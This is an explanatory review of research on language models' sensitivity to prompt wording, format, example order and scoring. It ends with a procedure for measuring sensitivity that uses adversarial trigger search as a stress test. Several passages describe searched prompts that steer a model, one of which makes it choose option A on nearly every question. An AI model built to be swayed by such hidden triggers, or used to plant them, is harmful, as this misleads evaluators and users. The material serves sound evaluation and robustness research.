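Shin and colleagues treated the scores that models reached with *AutoPrompt* triggers as lower bounds on what the models knew. These triggers raised scores above those from handwritten prompts without changing the models, so a score from one prompt depends on both the model and the prompt. If two models are tested with the same prompt, one may score higher only because the prompt suits it better.

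Models can be sensitive to ordinary prompts as well as trigger prompts. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's output or score changes when the prompt changes in ways that should not matter, such as a different separator or a reworded request.

### How the question arose

Some of the research on prompt sensitivity grew directly out of trigger search. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021), Lu, Bartolo and colleagues cite *AutoPrompt* as evidence that a prompt's template strongly affects accuracy, and ask whether the order of its examples does too. Wallace and Feng, who had worked on the 2019 triggers, also co-wrote *Calibrate Before Use* (2021). According to *Order Matters* (2025), that paper showed that reordering a prompt's examples could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points.

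In an earlier comparison, handwritten prompts beat several automatic searches on average, which seemed to show that models benefit from meaningful instructions. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) tested whether this was true.

*Spurious Prompts*, by Batorski and colleagues, searches for text that seems unrelated to a task but changes the model's score. It cites this research on sensitivity but neither *AutoPrompt* nor the 2019 triggers, so it looks like a parallel discovery of searched prompts.

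### Wrong instructions that work

Someone who understands instructions should do better with good instructions than with wrong ones. Webson and Pavlick used RTE, a set of sentence pairs in which a model must predict whether the first sentence entails the second. Before seeing any results, they wrote more than 30 templates of five kinds.

| Kind of template | Example of the text placed between the sentences |
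|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that" |
| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as" |
| Extremely misleading | "is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | A remark about boiling bonito flakes |
| Empty | Nothing |

They trained several models on 4 to 256 examples written in each template, and tested GPT-3 without training by putting 16 examples in its prompt. Irrelevant templates worked about as well as instructive ones for every model. Empty templates did much worse, so the models weren't just ignoring the added text. Every model did better with instructive templates than with at least one of the two misleading kinds, but which kind lowered performance more varied by model.

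The examples could explain much of this, since a model can learn the task from them whatever the template's wording. More surprisingly, T0++, a model trained on hundreds of handwritten prompts for other tasks, was right 78% of the time without examples, whether the text between the sentences was "Is that grammatically correct?" or "Are we justified in saying". All the sentences are grammatical, so a model that answered the grammar question would always say yes and score 52.7%. When the text was a complaint about Middle English inflections, T0++ still scored 72%.

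The wording did have some effect on T0++, which was significantly more accurate with instructive templates as a group than with any other kind. It also scored high with bad templates, possibly because it could infer the task from cues in the input, such as two closely related sentences and a choice between "yes" and "no".

The answer words mattered more than the instructions. After 32 training examples, swapping "yes" and "no" lowered the median accuracy of ALBERT, a relative of BERT, by 22.2 percentage points. Misleading templates with "yes" and "no" as the answers often did much better than good instructions with "cat" and "dog". A person could learn to say "cat" for entailment after a few examples, but many of the models were still below 60% accuracy after 64 examples.

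These experiments measured insensitivity to the prompt. Changing the instruction should have affected the models' output but often didn't. A model that gives the same answers under every prompt would appear perfectly stable even if it ignored the instructions.

### The order of the examples

A few-shot prompt contains some solved examples before the question. Lu and colleagues put four labeled film reviews in all 24 possible orders and tested each order on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of different sizes. Some orders gave an accuracy above 85%, while others gave about 50%, no better than guessing.

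If the examples in a prompt are independent, their order carries no information about the task. Wenliang and colleagues make the same point about coin flips, where an ideal predictor responds only to the number of heads and tails. They add that ordinary neural networks are unlikely to behave this way. Reordering independent examples is a particularly clean test of sensitivity because nobody has to judge whether two prompts mean the same thing.

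An order of examples that worked well for one model often worked badly for another. One order scored 88.7% on GPT-2 XL and 51.6% on the next smaller GPT-2. Between two sizes of GPT-3, the correlation between the rankings of the orders was 0.05. Adding more examples raised accuracy but did not remove the variation. Larger models varied less on some tasks. For the largest GPT-3, the standard deviation across orders and sets of examples was only 0.6 points on film reviews, but 7.3 points on separating subjective from objective sentences.

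Most of the bad orders made the model favour one label. Lu and colleagues used this to pick orders without labelled test data. They had the model write new texts similar to the examples, classified these texts with each order, and calculated the entropy of the predicted labels. An order that splits the texts evenly between two labels has an entropy of 0.69, and one that gives 90% of them the same label has an entropy of 0.33. On film reviews, GPT-2 XL averaged 66.8% accuracy over all the orders and 81.8% over the four with the highest entropy. The best four orders, chosen using the correct answers, averaged 86.1%.

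The method raised accuracy by a relative 13% on average across eleven tasks. Eight of these tasks had balanced labels, which favours a method that looks for balanced predictions. The result fits Shi and colleagues' later finding that effective prompts for GPT-2 tend to even out its answers.

### Formatting that preserves meaning

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, studied changes that few people would think worth reporting. They wrote a grammar that generates formats such as "Passage: … || Answer: …" and varies the separators, spacing, capital letters and numbering. The instructions, examples and order stayed the same. They defined the spread of a model's scores as

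$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i, \mathcal{D}) - \min_i m(p_i, \mathcal{D})$$

where $m(p_i, \mathcal{D})$ is the accuracy with format $p_i$ on the dataset $\mathcal{D}$.

Testing every format on every question would take too many runs, so their method, FormatSpread, concentrates on the formats that might be best or worst. It spends half of its runs looking for the best format. At each step it draws a plausible accuracy for each format, given the results so far, and tests the format with the highest draw on a new batch of questions. It then looks for the worst format in the same way. FormatSpread needs only the model's outputs. Pryzant and colleagues used a similar approach to divide test runs among candidate prompts.

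With ten random formats for each of 53 tasks, the median spread was 7.5 points across the models and numbers of examples tested. The largest reported difference was 76 points, on LLaMA-2-13B. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 over 320 formats. Larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions did not eliminate the sensitivity to format.

Formatting could also reverse comparisons between models. When LLaMA-2-70B and LLaMA-2-13B differed by at least two points with one format, the lower-scoring model won by at least two points with another format 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 questions, so a larger test set would not have revealed the problem. The researchers recommend reporting a range of scores across plausible formats.

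That recommendation was adopted slowly. In *POSIX*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024) observed that model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models, often contained no analysis of prompt sensitivity. They argued that users generally prefer the less sensitive of two models with similar benchmark scores.

### Does the scoring cause the sensitivity?

Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. A program that looks for one exact form of an answer will mark a correct paraphrase wrong. If some prompts lead to more paraphrases than others, accuracy will seem to change even when the model's answers are equally good. Some multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities the model gives to the options instead of reading its answer, which can also misjudge a model that would have answered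 correctly in its own words.

The researchers wrote 12 templates with GPT-4o's help and tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025. They scored the answers in the usual rigid way, then had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each one meant the same as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% with rigid scoring. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points, but only 0.5 with the judge. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judge's scores, which cannot be right if 12 scores have such a small standard deviation.)

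The next table shows how consistently the models ranked across templates. A correlation of 1 means that the models came in the same order with every template. The last column comes from human markers, who read one model's answers to 50 questions with all 12 templates.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rigid scoring | Rank correlation, judge | Questions always right or always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
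| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

The rule-based scorer in the MATH row already recognised equivalent formulas, and its results were as stable as the judge's. Good scoring therefore does not require a language model.

The correlations involve only four models, except on MATH, so small differences can change them a lot. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of four lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8. The correlation of 0.50 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, may therefore be low only because the models had similar scores.

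The human results suggest more sensitivity than the standard deviations do. Across all six benchmarks, changing the template changed whether the model was right on 27% of the questions. Average accuracy can hide such changes. If a model answers questions 1 to 80 of a 100-question test correctly with one prompt and questions 21 to 100 with another, it scores 80% both times, but the result changes on 40 questions. On GPQA, where a small model probably guesses often, the template changed the result on almost half of the questions.

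The choice of judge can also affect the measured sensitivity. Gemini's standard deviation on ARC-Challenge was 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini judged its answers and 2.0 points when Gemini judged them itself, though both values are small.

The objection applies to some of the earlier studies more than others. Sclar and colleagues mostly ranked the allowed answers by probability, one of the methods that Hua and colleagues criticise. They found even larger spreads when they looked for an exact answer at the start of the output. Some of those spreads would probably shrink with better scoring. The bad orders in the study by Lu and colleagues are harder to explain this way, because a model that labels nearly every review "positive" is wrong about the negative ones however its answers are scored.

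Hua and colleagues varied the wording and format of a request but did not study the order of examples. *Order Matters*, from the same year, still reports that order is important and that orders that work well everywhere are hard to find. Rigid scoring may also be the right test when software has to read the answer, since a correct answer in the wrong form can break the software.

### Searched prompts on recent models

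GPT-4o's paraphrases are unlikely to include the prompts that affect a model most. Batorski and colleagues looked for stronger effects in four open models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. They used Qwen3.5-27B to write candidate prompts, starting with 24 about things like bells, lanterns or sealed archives, followed by three rounds of 24 variations on the best five. They tested each round mostly on new questions, but included some old ones so that later prompts would still work on them.

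The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks. The second column shows the best of seven standard prompts, such as a request to reason step by step. PromptWizard tunes a prompt to each benchmark.

| Model | Best standard prompt | PromptWizard | Spurious prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8% | 39.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
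| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1% | 68.0% | 73.2% |

The spurious prompts clearly did best only on the largest model. One likely reason is that the researchers stopped every answer after 256 tokens. A model prompted to reason at length may reach this limit before it gives an answer, and many of the spurious prompts ask for brevity. One of them, which scored 73.3% on Qwen3.5-27B when used for all seven benchmarks, tells the model to leave out introductions and explanations and give only the result. Repeating the test with a higher limit would show how much of the advantage comes from shorter answers.

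The limit may not explain everything. The best prompt for Qwen3.5-27B on a set of mathematics problems is a request to describe a scribe copying a forbidden text by candlelight, with no instruction to keep the reply short. It scored 46%, compared with 34% for the best standard prompt, though the test probably had only about 100 problems.

Some of the prompts also describe the task through metaphor. One tells the model that four tiles fall into a tray and only one fits the empty slot, much as only one of four answers is correct in a multiple-choice question. Batorski and colleagues found that the model's vectors for spurious prompts were no closer to its vectors for task descriptions than those for random unrelated prompts were. But this comparison can miss metaphors. When they divided one prompt into parts, they labelled its sentence about four cards in a drawer as a "reframing" of the four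 answers.

In the most striking result, Qwen3.5-27B chose option A on 99.7% of GPQA questions when given a searched prompt, compared with 92.2% when simply told to pick the first answer. One of the prompts for this goal says that only the first breath in a cave makes a cloud and asks for "the letter of the first breath", so a model that picks A may have understood the metaphor. Similar hints meant to make the same model answer mathematics questions with prime numbers worked only 15% of the time, compared with 66% for the plain command.

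The researchers also searched for gibberish prompts, but only on GPQA. These are the results for Qwen3.5-27B.

| Goal | Best standard prompt or plain command | Readable spurious prompt | Gibberish prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 41.1% | 54.4% | 55.2% |
| Wrong answer | 71.1% | 72.2% | 63.3% |
| Option A | 92.2% | 99.7% | 56.7% |

The gibberish prompts gave about the same accuracy as the readable ones. The difference of 0.8 points is less than one question, since the percentages imply a test of about 90 questions. But the gibberish prompts also contained some readable text. One includes "Pick the mark", "No extra text", "Do not write more" and an instruction for giving the final letter. An obvious control would be to remove the gibberish and keep those words. If accuracy stayed at 55%, that would suggest the gibberish had contributed nothing.

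None of these prompts reliably made the model choose wrong answers on GPQA. Random guessing among four options is wrong 75% of the time, and the model was wrong less often than that with each of the three kinds of prompt.

Batorski and colleagues say that their prompts transfer poorly between models and benchmarks. A prompt found on medical questions lowered OLMo's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 89.7% to 14.2%. Much of this drop may come from the scoring, because their published prompts for multiple-choice tests include an instruction to answer with a letter, which is always wrong when the answer is a number. Losses were often small when a prompt was moved between models on the same benchmark. OLMo's prompt for medical questions scored 38.4% on Llama-3.2-1B, two points below the prompt found for Llama.

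Scoring can't explain all the steering, because a model that chooses A almost every time has changed its behaviour. Still, the strongest effects came from prompts with a readable hint. The study gives good evidence that unusual instructions can steer these models, but much weaker evidence that meaningless text can. It also doesn't establish how far the results apply to much larger commercial models.

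### A procedure for measuring sensitivity

The studies suggest the following procedure for comparing models.

1. Decide which changes should not matter, and sample at least ten prompts that differ only in those ways. Vary the wording, the separators, the answer labels and the order of any examples. Choose the prompts before seeing any scores, and have someone check that they ask for the same thing.
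2. Add one deliberately wrong instruction as a control. If the model does as well with it as with the others, its steadiness may come from ignoring the instructions.
3. Fix the scoring method and use it for every model and prompt. Accept any answer with the right meaning, and count answers in the wrong form separately. Check a sample by hand, including answers from the prompt with the lowest score.
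4. Give every prompt the same questions, settings and output limit. The limit should be high enough that the model can finish its answers.
5. Report the mean, the standard deviation, the spread and the worst score, along with the share of questions on which the result changes from prompt to prompt.
6. Search for a trigger as a stress test, and report its score separately from the others.

Even equally good prompts will show some spread between the highest and lowest measured accuracy. Suppose ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 80%, and each is tested on its own set of 100 questions. Chance alone will produce an average spread of about 12 points. With 1,000 questions per prompt, the average falls to about 4 points, and using the same questions for every prompt usually lowers it further. The spread also grows with the number of prompts, so two spreads are comparable only if they come from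 the same number of prompts.

An invented example shows what the extra figures add. Two models each take a test with the same five prompts.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 81, 79, 62, 80, 78 | 74, 75, 76, 74, 76 |
| Mean | 76 | 75 |
| Best | 81 | 76 |
| Worst | 62 | 74 |
| Spread | 19 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | 7.9 | 1.0 |

Model A has the higher mean and best score, and it outscores B with four of the five prompts. Someone who tested only the third prompt would conclude that B was better by 14 points. A company that writes one prompt and never changes it should probably choose A and avoid the third prompt. If customers write their own prompts, B may be the safer choice, depending on how common prompts like the third one are and how serious a wrong answer would be.

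Before choosing, the company should read A's answers to the third prompt, because the low score may be a scoring error. For example, the prompt may number the options while the scorer accepts only letters. If correct scoring raises the 62 to 79, A's mean becomes 79.4, its spread falls to 3, and its worst score is better than B's best. If the answers are wrong, the original comparison stands.

For the stress test, the trigger has to lower accuracy without changing the correct answer or telling the model to give a wrong one. Word filters alone can't ensure this, as the prompt about the first breath shows, so a person should read the winning string. Wenliang and colleagues found that the best prompt often changes from one sample of data to another, so it makes sense to repeat the search on several samples and give more weight to how far accuracy falls than to which string caused it. The controls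 for any new trigger, such as questions not used in the search and random strings of the same length, apply here too.

### Average sensitivity and the worst case

A model can be steady under paraphrase and still have triggers, because the two tests measure different quantities. If $m(p)$ is the model's accuracy with prompt $p$, they are

$$\text{average} = \mathbb{E}_{p \sim Q}[m(p)], \qquad \text{worst case} = \min_{p \in S} m(p)$$

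Here $Q$ is the distribution of prompts people are likely to write, and $S$ is the set of strings the search may use. The average depends mostly on common prompts, while a single very rare string can determine the worst case.

Random sampling reveals little about rare strings. If 100 randomly chosen prompts all work well, the usual statistical upper bound on the failure rate for such prompts is about 3%. Even if only one string in a billion were harmful, GPT-2's vocabulary would still contain about $3 \times 10^{14}$ harmful five-token strings. A sample of paraphrases would almost certainly miss them, because most of these strings aren't ordinary language. A search can find them because it uses each result to decide what to try next.

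Suppose a search finds a trigger that cuts model B's accuracy to 12%, while the worst trigger it finds for model A leaves A at 45%. B would still be steadier on ordinary prompts, but it would be more vulnerable if someone tried to make it fail, or if strange text could reach it by accident from a web page or a damaged file.

The measured worst case also depends on the search. Running a search longer can only lower the lowest score it finds or leave it unchanged, on the questions it uses, so a weak search makes a model look robust. A fair comparison of two models uses the same trigger length, the same number of runs and, if possible, the same level of access to each model. Gradients may help the search find more damaging triggers for an open model than for a commercial one that shows only its outputs, even if the commercial model is no more robust.
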